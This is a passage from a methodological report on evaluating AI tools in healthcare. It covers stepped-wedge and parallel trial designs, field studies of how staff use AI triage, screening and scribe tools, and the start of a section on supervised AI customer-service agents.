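| Site A | No AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Site B | No AI | No AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Site C | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI | AI |
| Site D | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI | AI |

Until a site switches, it serves as a control for the sites that already have the tool.

The design suits a tool that everyone will get but that the organisation can only introduce site by site, perhaps because a single team does all the training. A department that can turn the tool on and off from day to day can run a switchback experiment instead, without needing other sites. A stepped wedge is an awkward choice if managers haven't decided whether they want the tool, because every site will have it by the time the results arrive.

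### The standard model and the background trend

The usual analysis comes from Hussey and Hughes (2007):

outcome = site effect + period effect + treatment effect + error

The site effect covers lasting differences, such as one hospital always being slower than another. The period effect covers anything that changes at all sites at once, such as a winter surge or a new national guideline. The treatment effect applies to every case from the moment its site switches, and the error is whatever remains.

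The model needs a period effect because most cases without AI come early in the trial and most cases with AI come late. A background trend that would have happened without the tool can therefore look like an effect of the tool. In an example calculated for this report, the tool in the table above has no effect, but waits at every site fall by 2 minutes a period for other reasons, from 100 minutes in period 1 to 92 in period 5.

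| What the analysis adjusts for | Apparent saving from AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 minutes |
| Site | 5 minutes |
| Site and period | None |

On average, cases with AI come from period 4 and cases without it from period 2, so the raw comparison includes two periods of improvement unrelated to AI. Adjusting for site alone increases the error, because within each site the periods with AI come on average two and a half periods later than those without it. Adding period effects removes the error. When site A switches, its wait falls by 2 minutes, but waits also fall by 2 minutes at the three sites that haven't switched, so the model estimates the fall as a period effect.

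### Why a few sites give weak evidence

Waits at the same hospital tend to be similar, just as one clinician's cases are. The intracluster correlation (ICC) expresses this as the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between sites. In a trial that simply compares some sites with others, the correlation divides the effective number of patients by

1 + (patients per site − 1) × ICC

With four hospitals, 60 patients at each and an ICC of 0.05, the sample size is effectively divided by about 4, so 240 patients carry as much information as 61 independent ones. Recruiting more patients at the same hospitals soon adds little, because at this ICC even an unlimited number of patients at one hospital would carry no more information than 20 independent ones.

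A stepped wedge avoids part of this loss because it also compares each site with itself, which cancels lasting differences between sites. It doesn't cancel changes that happen at only one site. If site B hires two experienced nurses in the month it switches, the estimate of the tool's effect will include theirs. Such coincidences tend to average out over 20 sites, but with four sites, a single coincidence can produce most of the result. It's also hard to tell how uncertain the result is when one site switches at a time, because there is no second site switching at the same time to show how much the change varies.

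*Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses a trial with this problem. Eleven hospitals began, one at a time, to order palliative care by default for seriously ill patients, about 24,000 in all. Doctors could cancel the order, much as they can ignore an AI alert. The original investigators found that the default order hardly changed how long patients stayed in hospital. But when the same investigators estimated the effect of the palliative care itself, they found that it shortened stays by about 9%, a statistically significant reduction.

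The two results are inconsistent. The default order raised the share of patients who saw a palliative care team from 17% to 44% and shortened the average stay by about 0.5%. If the order worked only through those extra consultations, each one would have shortened a stay by about 2% (0.5 ÷ 0.27). Zhang and colleagues used methods that keep the two analyses consistent. Their estimates suggested a larger effect than the original analysis, but the effect was no longer statistically significant. A sample of 24,000 patients was too small to settle the question, partly because they came from only 11 hospitals.

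### Four stroke hospitals in Houston

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports an early stepped-wedge trial of AI, which ran at four Houston stroke centres from January 2021 to February 2022. Software from Viz.ai checked CT scans for a blocked large artery in the brain and sent an alert to the stroke team's phones. The team could also view the images and message each other in the app. The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, a procedure in which doctors remove the clot through a tube.

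The four hospitals started using the alerts one at a time, six weeks apart, after an initial four months without them. The researchers chose this over randomising individual patients because they feared that staff would be unsure whether to expect an alert, which could harm patients in an emergency. All four hospitals sent their scans to the software from the start, so technicians could fix connection problems before anyone relied on it.

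| Outcome | Change with the software | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival to start of thrombectomy, main model | 11.2 minutes less | 4.2 to 18.2 less |
| Arrival to start of thrombectomy, also adjusted for calendar time | 11.3 minutes less | 0.5 to 22.1 less |
| CT scan to start of thrombectomy | 9.8 minutes less | 2.6 to 16.9 less |
| Arrival to clot-dissolving drug | 3.5 minutes less | 9.1 less to 2.2 more |
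| Length of stay | 0.4 days less | 2.6 less to 1.7 more |

The main model adjusted for the hospital and for patients' age, sex and stroke severity, but not for calendar time. A background trend could therefore look like a benefit, as it did in the site-only analysis in the earlier example. Such a trend was plausible because US stroke centres have to track the time to thrombectomy for their certification and constantly try to shorten it.

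A sensitivity analysis adjusted for the number of months since the trial began. The estimate barely changed, but its interval became about 50% wider and almost reached zero. This adjusted result is the one to quote, although a single term for months removes only a steady trend. Separate period effects could also account for a bad winter or a Covid wave.

Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues also looked for a trend among the patients treated before their hospital switched, and found a fall of only 0.007 minutes a day, which could easily be chance. This is weak evidence that there was no trend, because the published P value implies a confidence interval from a fall of about 0.06 minutes a day to a rise of 0.05. A fall of 0.06 minutes a day would add up to 11 minutes over six months, as much as the whole estimated effect.

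The pattern of the savings is better evidence that the software helped. Nearly 10 of the 11 minutes came after the CT scan, when the alert arrives. The time to the clot-dissolving drug changed little. Doctors can decide to give that drug without finding the blocked artery, but a general improvement in stroke care would probably have shortened the time to it too. The saving didn't necessarily come from the AI's reading of the scan, though. The messaging may have helped, and staff may have moved faster because colleagues could now see how long they took.

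The researchers put the academic hospital last because its many trainees needed more preparation, and randomised the order of the other three. Three hospitals can switch in only six different orders, so a test based only on the random order could never give a P value below one in six, or 17%. With all four in random order, the limit would have been one in 24, or about 4%. The trial's much smaller P value depends on the statistical model being right. If the academic hospital got faster late in the trial for reasons unrelated to the software, perhaps because new trainees gained experience, the model's estimate of the software's effect would include that improvement.

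Some doctors worked at more than one of the hospitals. They may have brought faster habits to sites that did not yet have the software, which would hide part of its effect.

The trial found no clear change in disability. The share of patients who could live independently after 90 days was 32% before the software and 42% afterwards, but the difference could be chance, and the adjusted odds ratio of 1.3 had an interval from 0.42 to 4.0. A trial of this size was unlikely to detect a realistic benefit. The stroke estimate that Thompson and colleagues used for AI triage implies that treating 100 patients 11 minutes sooner would leave about 3 of them with less disability. Even if all three became independent, detecting a rise from 32% to 35% would take about 7,800 patients, before allowing for similarity among patients in the same hospital.

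Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, a statistically significant difference in the raw figures. That drop seems far too large for 11 minutes to explain, and Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues have no clear explanation for it. Fewer of the later patients had a blockage in the internal carotid artery, which carries a higher risk of death, though that difference could be due to chance. The trial also began during a severe Covid wave. If the earlier patients were sicker in ways that the model didn't adjust for, that may also explain some of the difference in treatment times.

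### The Wisconsin scribe trial

A stepped wedge can switch individual workers instead of sites if the outcome doesn't depend on a shared queue. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial of an AI scribe made by Abridge at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. The trial randomised 66 volunteer clinicians, 48 of them physicians, to three groups with different starting dates.

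The analysis included a separate starting level for each clinician and a separate effect for each period, so it handled the background trend better than the Houston trial's main model. The starting levels mattered because the third group was more burned out than the others before the trial, with an average score of 2.74 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.36 and 2.33, and it also waited longest for the scribe. In a raw comparison, some of that group's burnout would have looked like an effect of not having a scribe.

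The results below, apart from the last row, come from the summary in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, with hours converted to minutes.

| Outcome | Change with the scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion and disengagement, 5-point scale | 0.44 points lower | 0.25 to 0.62 lower |
| Professional fulfilment, 5-point scale | 0.14 points higher | 0.004 to 0.28 higher |
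| Time on notes per day | 22 minutes less | 10 to 33 less |
| Work outside working hours per day | 30 minutes less | 5 to 54 less |
| Work outside working hours, without the top 3% of daily figures | 11 minutes less | 0 to 23 less |

The interval for fulfilment excludes zero, but the investigators didn't count the gain as significant. They had two primary outcomes and split the usual 5% threshold between them, so each needed a P value below 0.025. *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Xi, 2026) reports a P value of 0.04 for fulfilment.

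The saving in after-hours work depends heavily on extreme values. Some of these arose because the investigators scaled each clinician's time to an eight-hour working day. For example, a clinician with one scheduled hour who spent two hours in the records system would count as having spent 16. Without the top 3% of daily figures, the saving fell from 30 minutes to 11 and was no longer significant. The saving on notes remained when the investigators removed the top 0.5%.

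Burnout is harder to judge because clinicians reported it themselves and knew whether they had the scribe. Those still waiting for it may have felt worse because of the wait, which would exaggerate the benefit. Participants also used the scribe for a median of 71% of notes, compared with about a third of visits for physicians in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, the parallel trial in *NEJM AI*.

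Accounts of the trial differ on when the groups switched. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) gives weeks 1, 7 and 13, while a copy of the trial's registry record at Syfrah (2024) lists weeks 7, 13 and 19. The scribe wrote 38% of all notes during the trial. At 71% use, the earlier dates would give about 53% and the later ones about 36%, so the later dates fit better, although the two percentages may not count the same notes. The earlier dates would limit what the trial can show, because the first group would have had only a baseline measurement without the scribe, and the second half would have had no comparison group.

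The hospital couldn't control when the supplier updated the scribe. Period effects don't correct for these updates, because an update affects only clinicians who already have the tool. So the investigators checked every two weeks for sudden changes in how much clinicians used the scribe and how long they spent on records, and found none.

*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that the team caught a serious problem in the pilot. A change to the note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis codes from 79% to 35% until the team redesigned the template and trained the users. If this had happened halfway through the trial, the early and late groups would have tested different tools.

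UW Health has since given the scribe to more than 550 clinicians. The number using remote human scribes has fallen from 250 to 35, which Afshar and Baumann say has cut costs by $4.4 million. This may matter more to the health system than the minutes saved on notes, but it isn't a finding of the randomised comparison.

### Effects that grow or fade with use

The standard model assumes that a tool has its full effect in the first period after a site switches, and the effect then stays the same. With AI tools, the effect will often change over time. Staff may need months to learn when to trust a tool, or they may read its alerts carefully at first and later ignore them. The benefit may also come only after the organisation has fixed early problems, as happened at Penda.

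In such cases, the standard model's estimate can be far from the average effect. In the next table, calculated for this report, the four-site trial tests four tools that each save 5 minutes on average over four periods of use, with no background trend or random error.

| Minutes saved in the 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th period of use | Average saving | Standard model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
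| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 5 | −3 |

The model underestimates the benefit of a tool that staff learn to use and overestimates the benefit of one they come to ignore. It makes the last tool look harmful, although that tool never lengthens a wait.

This happens because the model also uses sites that already have the tool to estimate the period effects. When site D switches in period 5, sites A, B and C already have AI, so the model uses their change from period 4 to period 5 to estimate how site D would have changed without it. If their savings are still growing, the model counts that growth as a background trend and subtracts it from site D's result. The figures in the table come from a version of the model that treats each site's level as a separate unknown. The original version, which treats the levels as random draws, gives less extreme results when sites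 are similar.

*Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* (Halkiewicz and Alexeev, 2026) calculates how much an effect can vary over time before the standard analysis becomes unreliable. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true average effect in 95% of trials. In an analysis with separate site levels, that share can drop to 90% once the effect typically varies around its average by about 12% of the effect the trial was designed to detect. For example, if a trial is designed to detect a 10-minute saving, and the actual saving grows from 8.4 minutes in the first period of use to 11.6 in the fourth, the interval would contain the true average in about 91% of trials. Adding sites in the same pattern doesn't raise the limit on variation, because the error comes from the design, not the sample size.

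The main remedy is to estimate a separate effect for the first period of use, the second and so on, and then average them. This removes the error but needs much more data. Halkiewicz and Alexeev cite a 2026 finding by Kenny and colleagues that keeping the same statistical power commonly takes 1.5 to 3 times the sample, and often more. Extra periods before the first switch help, but extra periods after the last switch add little, because every site already has the tool by then.

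Another option is to assume a shape for the effect, such as a straight-line rise or a fast start that levels off. This leaves fewer quantities to estimate, but the results can be wrong if the assumed shape is wrong. *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (2026) found that effects that build up gradually still require substantially more sites than immediate ones. In its examples, a short delay followed by the full effect reduced power only slightly, as long as the analysis allowed for the delay.

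Choosing the simple model because a test found no change in the effect over time is risky, since the test can miss a change that matters. Halkiewicz and Alexeev illustrate this with a trial of digital support for tuberculosis patients at 18 clinics. The test found no change, but it had only a 37% chance of detecting variation large enough to halve the interval's coverage. The Wisconsin investigators also found no sign that the scribe's effect changed over the trial. That is mildly encouraging, but it can't rule out a moderate change, or one that takes longer than 24 weeks.

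### The stepped double wedge

Even an accurate curve of the effect over time doesn't show why the effect changes. Staff might check less carefully as they get used to the tool, or lose some of the skill they had without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, only 51 of which dealt with repeated use in any way. It proposes a "stepped double wedge", in which some people start using the tool at staggered times, others stop at staggered times, one group always has it and another never does.

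The table shows one period of such a trial, with error rates invented for this report.

| Group | Periods 1 and 2 | Period 3 | Errors in period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No AI | No AI | 20% |
| New users | No AI | AI | 14% |
| Always | AI | AI | 17% |
| Former users | AI | No AI | 23% |

Four comparisons give four different effects:

- The immediate effect compares new users with people who never had the tool. Here, the tool prevents 6 errors per 100 decisions when people first use it.
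- The habituation effect compares long-term users with new ones. Long-term users make 3 more errors per 100.
- The global effect compares always with never. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, a reduction of 3 errors per 100.
- The skilling effect compares former users with people who never had the tool. Former users make 3 more errors per 100, which suggests that they have lost some skill.

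The hospital would learn only the global effect from an ordinary parallel trial, and might conclude that it needs a better model. The full results suggest improving how people use the current one instead. Halving the habituation effect, perhaps by training staff or hiding the advice until they have made their own decision, would prevent another 1.5 errors per 100. The hospital can also use the skilling effect to predict what would happen if the software went down for a day.

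Trials that randomise individual decisions can't separate these effects. The same doctor uses the tool on some cases and not on others, so her decisions without AI already reflect what she has learned or forgotten through using it. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the result if doctors come to trust the tool too much, tire of its alerts, or learn when to rely on it.

The double wedge has so far been studied only through mathematical analysis and simulations. It assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial and that one person's use of the tool doesn't affect a colleague's decisions. The method covers tools that recommend a single decision, which excludes most uses of large language models, although Wang and Baiocchi think the same concerns apply to those uses.

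Taking the tool away may be the hardest part in practice. The Wisconsin team interviewed ten participants after the trial, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if they lost the scribe. A hospital could use planned outages or staff moves to measure some of the skilling effect, but these events wouldn't be random.

### Stepped wedge or parallel trial

In a parallel cluster trial, half the sites get the tool at the same time and the others don't get it until the trial ends. Whether this design needs fewer cases than a stepped wedge depends largely on how much the sites differ. For this report, we compared the stepped wedge with a parallel trial in which two of the four sites get the tool after period 1 and the other two never do. If all the sites are alike, the parallel trial needs about 38% fewer cases for the same precision, because its sites are evenly split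 in every period after the first. If the sites differ so much that only changes within a site are informative, it needs almost twice as many. Both figures assume that the tool's effect is constant.

If the effect may change with use, a parallel design is more attractive. All the sites that adopt the AI start together, so a site that is still learning never serves as the control for one that has just switched, and the simple analysis gives the average effect over the trial. Halkiewicz and Alexeev cite work by Lee and Cheung (2024) showing that a parallel trial with a baseline period usually gives the most precise estimates of average and long-term effects. A stepped wedge gives the most precise estimate of the effect in the first period of use, which is rarely the effect a hospital most wants to know.

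A parallel trial also lets managers drop a tool that doesn't work before the other half of the sites pay for it. But the organisation has to start several sites at once, and sites that expect the tool may not agree to wait until the end. With very few sites, a parallel trial also has fewer possible random assignments than a stepped-wedge trial. With four hospitals, there are only six ways to choose the two that get the tool, but 24 orders in which all four can switch to it one at a time.

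A compromise is to switch most sites in steps but keep a few waiting until after the trial, so that every period has a control. For a trial with 24 sites and five periods, Halkiewicz and Alexeev calculate that estimating a separate effect for each period of use multiplies the variance by 2.27 compared with the standard analysis. Keeping four sites waiting reduces that to 1.52. The trial then needs about one and a half times as many sites as it would under the standard analysis, instead of 2.27 times as many, but those four sites wait longer.

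## Observing how people work with the system

Even a well-run trial can show that an AI tool made no difference but not why. Staff may have ignored the tool, the internet connection may have been too slow, or the next department may have had no free appointments, and each problem needs a different remedy. Sociotechnical evaluation looks for the reason by studying the model, the staff, their rules and their equipment as one system. Researchers watch people at work, interview them and check what they learn against records.

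Most researchers still don't study AI in healthcare this way. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI and found that they usually measured short-term performance on a task. About 86% reported positive findings, but many took place in controlled settings, and relatively few linked the collaboration to results for patients or the health system.

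### Eye screening in Thailand

An early field study shows what an accuracy test can miss. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google model that checks eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. Over eight months, they regularly visited 11 Thai clinics to watch and interview the nurses who took the photographs.

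Before they had the AI, nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs to an eye specialist in batches covering several weeks, and got the results one to two weeks later. If a photograph looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message and usually had an answer within days. The model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that, in practice, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images because their quality was too low. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient whose image was rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing images. The software also had to upload each image, and a nurse at a clinic with a slow connection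 said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

The model itself was accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) probably reports the accuracy study that ran alongside the fieldwork. Among 7,651 patients, the model's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, and its specificity of 95.4% was about the same as theirs.

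Rejected images can still cause more unnecessary journeys than wrong answers. In an example calculated for this report, a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sight-threatening disease. The software rejects the images of one patient in five, regardless of disease, and has the accuracy given above on the rest. False alarms send 33 patients without the disease to a specialist, and rejected images send another 180. A more accurate model would prevent at most 33 of these 213 journeys unless it could also read poor images.

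The researchers changed the procedure during the study. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, so the clinic no longer referred every such patient automatically. This presumably saved some patients a journey, but it gave the specialists more work, and Thailand had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes.

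Beede also reports that nurses could identify a positive result immediately, which led to quicker referrals. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, call the further benefit of more patients going to their appointments "implied but unproven" in the accuracy study. They add that specialist care might not be available for the extra patients.

### What to watch, ask and record

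A field study of this kind has five main steps:

1. **Watch the work before the tool arrives, and again once staff are used to it.** Without the first visit, an evaluator can mistake an old habit for a reaction to the AI. A nurse who retakes blurred photographs may always have done so.
2. **Interview every role that handles the case, including people downstream.** The person who books the scan may know more about a delay than the radiologist does. It helps to ask about the last case in which someone went against the tool, because people can describe a recent case more reliably than their general habits.
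3. **Compare the written procedure with what people do.** The procedure may say that a nurse reads the AI's result before speaking to the patient, while on a busy morning she reads all the results at lunchtime.
4. **Read the logs of overrides and workarounds.** An override is a decision against the tool's advice, and most systems can record it. Workarounds usually leave indirect traces, such as several photographs of the same eye within two minutes.
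5. **Turn each explanation into something measurable.** If nurses blame the connection, the evaluator can compare upload times with the number of patients screened each hour. If slow mornings are just as common when uploads are fast, the connection isn't the main cause.

Logs matter because people's accounts of their own behaviour can be wrong. The Nigerian health workers, for example, rated the LLM's help far more highly than the physicians did. The review by Strong and colleagues includes 57 studies that measured trust in AI, and 41 of them relied mainly on self-reports.

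### NASSS and a triage tool for family doctors

An evaluator who only watches the screen will miss causes such as a funding cut or a staff shortage. Greenhalgh and colleagues' 2017 NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability) is a guide to where else to look. It is meant to explain why organisations never take up a health technology, drop it or fail to extend it to other sites. Users judge whether each of its seven domains is simple, complicated or complex. The more domains are complex, the less likely the technology is to last.

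*Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) uses NASSS to organise its evaluation of a triage tool in NHS general practices. Patients fill in one of about 100 online questionnaires. The software, mostly rules based on clinical knowledge, then suggests which team should deal with the request, how urgently, and whether by phone, text, video or in person. Staff can accept all three suggestions with one click or change any of them.

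| Domain | What NASSS asks | What the evaluation found |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | How varied are the cases? | Almost any complaint, from ear infections to ingrowing toenails |
| Technology | Does it work dependably in this setting? | New features had little testing with users |
| Value proposition | Who gains, and who bears the cost? | Possible time savings for staff, but reports of extra effort for some patients |
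| Adopters | What do staff and patients have to do differently? | Up to five people dealt with one request, and some patients avoided the online form |
| Organisation | Does it have the capacity to change? | Delays pushed the launch from spring to late autumn, and the evaluation into winter |
| Wider context | Do policy and funding help? | The government had promoted remote care, then campaigned for face-to-face appointments |
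| Change over time | Can the tool and the organisation keep adapting? | Some questionnaires had changed, but the rules behind the suggestions had not caught up |

The evaluation found that the software could save time, depending on how a practice already worked, but found no evidence that it changed accuracy. The software suited the kind of practice the developer had mostly learned from, which had many online requests and a central team of doctors doing the triage. Elsewhere, receptionists or other staff without medical degrees made the decisions, or few patients used the online form. On some visits to these practices, the researchers struggled to find anyone using the new features. An average over all the practices would have hidden this difference.

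Some practices received more online requests than they could handle, so they closed the form after a short period or a set number of requests. An evaluator who looked only at the triage screen might have seen a manageable queue and missed the patients who could not submit a request.

The most useful finding for evaluators is that new urgency labels significantly shifted the share of patients at each level of urgency, without any influence from the algorithm. To prepare for the AI suggestions, practices replaced eight labels based on time, such as "24-hour" and "2-week", with three descriptive ones: urgent, soon and routine. Each old label had a set equivalent among the new ones, so the shares should have stayed about the same. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the shift would have looked like an effect of the AI. To separate the two effects, a practice can introduce the new labels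 first, measure for a few weeks, and only then switch on the suggestions.

NASSS can't show which of its seven domains caused a failure, because nearly every project has some difficulty in each. Wilson and colleagues also applied it after the evaluation, so the table organises their findings but doesn't test the framework's predictions. NASSS is probably most useful before a launch, when managers can still decide that a tool built around a central triage team doesn't suit a practice without one.

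### DECIDE-AI and the nurses who agreed

NASSS covers the whole organisation, while DECIDE-AI covers a single study. Vasey and colleagues published this guideline in 2022 for reports of early, small-scale studies in which AI advice affects the care of real patients. Such studies usually come after silent running and before a large trial. Among its 17 items specific to AI, DECIDE-AI asks researchers to report:

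- who used the system, what training they had and how their use changed as they gained experience
- which version they used, and any changes during the study
- where the advice came in the workflow, and whether people used it as intended
- how often users agreed with it, and why they departed from it
- errors, malfunctions and any risk to patients.

DECIDE-AI is a reporting checklist, so a study can satisfy it and still find that the tool is useless. Its question about why users disagree with the tool is easy to overlook, but an emergency-department study shows why the agreement rate alone isn't enough.

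*What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) describes a study by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that helps nurses at three US emergency departments rank patients by urgency. The tool predicts each patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission, and recommends a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Nurses recorded whether they agreed with the recommendation, then chose a level themselves. Nurses who often agreed generally did better than the tool alone, while those who rarely agreed did worse.

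Taylor and colleagues point out that the nurses who often agreed with the tool may simply have been better at triage, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that the second group should follow the tool more. In an example calculated for this report, there are two possible triage levels, and the AI picks the right one 80% of the time. Two nurses choose without looking at its advice, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

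| | Nurse's accuracy | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 90% | 74% |
| Nurse B | 60% | 56% |

Nurse A agrees with the AI more often than nurse B does, and performs better than the AI, while nurse B performs worse than it. This matches the pattern in the study, but the tool influences neither nurse in this example. To measure its influence, the department could ask nurses to record a level before they see the recommendation, at least for a sample of patients, then track how often they change it and whether the change is an improvement. That would take a few extra seconds per patient. It might also make nurses think harder than usual, so it shouldn't be the only measure.

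The same record would help explain the effect on waiting. In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) compared 180 days before and after the tool's introduction at each department. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and after adjusting for other factors they attributed about 16 minutes of the fall to the tool. Nurses put 35% of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 24%, and hospitals commonly send such patients to a fast-track area. The tool may therefore have saved time by identifying these patients more accurately, or merely by getting nurses to use the lower levels more often, which a change in the triage rules might also achieve. If the tool did identify them more accurately, most patients whom nurses moved to a less urgent level after seeing its advice should turn out to need little care.

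### The interviews alongside LungIMPACT

In LungIMPACT, alerts brought X-ray reports forward but not CT scans or diagnoses. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, conducted 34 interviews with staff at the five sites, 11 before the tool arrived and 23 after. They also interviewed staff from the company behind the tool and held workshops with 14 patients and carers.

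One site already had 13 reporting radiographers and offered same-day CT scans to patients with abnormal X-rays, so its staff saw little for the alerts to improve. At another, a radiologist said that there was no capacity for same-day scans and that fitting in the flagged patients would delay others. The alerts could therefore have failed for opposite reasons at the two sites. Patients also described delays that a tool for reading X-rays cannot shorten, because they happened before the X-ray, when family doctors dismissed the patients' symptoms.

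The interviews also revealed a possible harm. Radiographers remained responsible for their reports and tended to go along with the AI's flags even when they suspected a false alarm. One consultant radiographer thought this caution might lead to more CT referrals. Those referrals would lengthen the CT queue, which the alerts were meant to help patients join sooner.

The next table, drawn up for this report, lists ways a hospital could use its own records to check these explanations and two others that would fit the trial's result.

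| Explanation | What to record | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on the alert | Time from the alert to someone opening the image | Flagged images wait almost as long as others |
| The patient has already gone home | Whether she is still in the building when the report is ready | Patients still there get scans sooner, even with equally many free slots |
| The scanner is full | The first free CT slot when the report is ready, and the date of the scan | Most patients have the scan in or near the first free slot |
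| Staff follow doubtful flags to be safe | CT requests per 100 X-rays, and the share of scans that find nothing | Both rise after the tool arrives |

The trial's comparison can't test the last explanation, because staff saw the AI's marks on all days. To test it, a hospital would need records from before the tool arrived. The interviews pointed to a possible effect that the randomised comparison couldn't detect, but they can't show whether it happened or how large it was.

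The trial can also be used to check what staff said in interviews. Staff thought the alerts might be more useful in understaffed departments, but no single trust in the trial showed an effect on the time to CT or diagnosis. The results for individual trusts were less precise than the overall result, so staff may still be right.

### Small samples, observers and hindsight

Field studies are better at finding problems than at counting them. Someone who watches 30 independent cases has a 79% chance of seeing a workaround that happens in 5% of cases, but only a 26% chance of seeing one that happens in 1%. If three of ten nurses in a random sample describe a workaround, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all nurses who use it runs from about 7% to 65%. Once interviews have shown what to look for, evaluators can use logs to narrow that range with little effort.

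The choice of interviewees can matter more than their number. In the LungIMPACT interviews, the lead investigator at each site passed on the invitations, and participants suggested others. The interviewees were radiologists, radiographers, and IT and research staff. None came from the family doctors' surgeries or the lung clinics, although Woznitza places the bottleneck in the steps after the report. Two hospitals planned to take part but withdrew. Stavropoulou and colleagues wanted to ask them why, but their ethics approval covered only sites that had installed the tool. Before a study begins, an evaluator interested in nonadoption should ask for permission to interview any sites that drop out.

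People may also behave differently when someone is watching. A nurse may take more care with a photograph or follow a procedure she normally skips. If the software rejects 15% of images on days with an observer and 22% on other days, the observer has probably seen unusually careful work. Staff may be reluctant to criticise a tool in front of someone from the company that made it, and Beede worked for Google. The nurses in that study complained anyway, which makes their complaints more convincing than their praise.

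Hindsight is harder to correct. Almost any complaint from staff can look like the cause of a disappointing trial result, but researchers may never ask about the same complaint after a successful trial. The LungIMPACT interviews ended in January 2024, 11 months before the trial did, so staff couldn't fit their explanations to its result. However, the researchers published the interviews in the same month as the trial's results, and may have known those results when they chose which comments to emphasise. Evaluators can reduce this risk by writing down, before they see the results, what each explanation predicts and which finding would count against it.

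An even better test is to change the suspected cause. Suppose staff believe that a shortage of CT slots cancels the benefit of faster reports. The hospital could reserve a few slots each day for patients with suspicious X-rays, in weeks chosen at random, and vary the alerts separately. If the staff are right, the alerts should bring scans forward in the weeks with reserved slots and make little difference in the others. The hospital would also have to record how long other patients wait for a scan, since reserving slots leaves fewer for them.

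## AI agents that handle cases under human supervision

Most of the systems described so far flag, rank or advise, and a person then does the work. An AI agent carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools or talking to people. If a customer writes that a refund hasn't arrived, an agent can look up the order, ask for a screenshot and send the missing money. A worker supervises the agent and takes over the case if the agent gets stuck. This handover is called an escalation.

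An evaluator has to judge the whole case, from the first message to the last contact about the same problem, no matter who handled it. Asking the customer at the end of the chat isn't enough. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents on simulated phone calls, the caller said its goal was met in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those (54%) failed a check of what the agent had done.

The agent also changes the staff's work. Supervising it takes time even when nothing goes wrong. Escalated cases reach the worker in a worse state than new ones because the customer has already explained the problem once and may be annoyed. The company may also update the agent during a study.

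### Alibaba's customer service experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment from August 2024 on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. The experiment involved 647 remote gig workers, who typically handled about three chats at once. Alibaba randomly chose 302 to supervise an agent built on a large language model, while the other 345 worked without it. The data cover 680,676 chats from the 17 days of the trial and, apparently, the two weeks before it.

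The agent could take on only chats about standardised problems. These "eligible" chats made up 5.8% of the total, and the supervisors handled the rest themselves. Alibaba labelled chats as eligible or not in both groups, so the researchers could compare the same kind of chat across groups. The confidence intervals in the table were calculated for this report from the paper's standard errors.

| Change with the agent (95% confidence interval) | Eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
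|---|---|---|---|
| Chat duration | 15% shorter (10 to 21 shorter) | 1.8% shorter (0.4 to 3.1 shorter) | 3.1% shorter (1.8 to 4.5 shorter) |
| Customer rating, 1 to 5 | 0.41 lower (0.19 to 0.64 lower) | 0.09 higher (0.03 to 0.16 higher) | 0.06 higher (0.01 lower to 0.12 higher) |
| Repeat contact within seven days | 2.3 points higher (0.6 lower to 5.2 higher) | 0.2 points higher (0.6 lower to 1.0 higher) | 0.3 points higher (0.5 lower to 1.1 higher) |

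The paper reports the first drop in duration as 16.8%, but that figure is a change in the logarithm of duration, equivalent to a drop of about 15% in duration itself.

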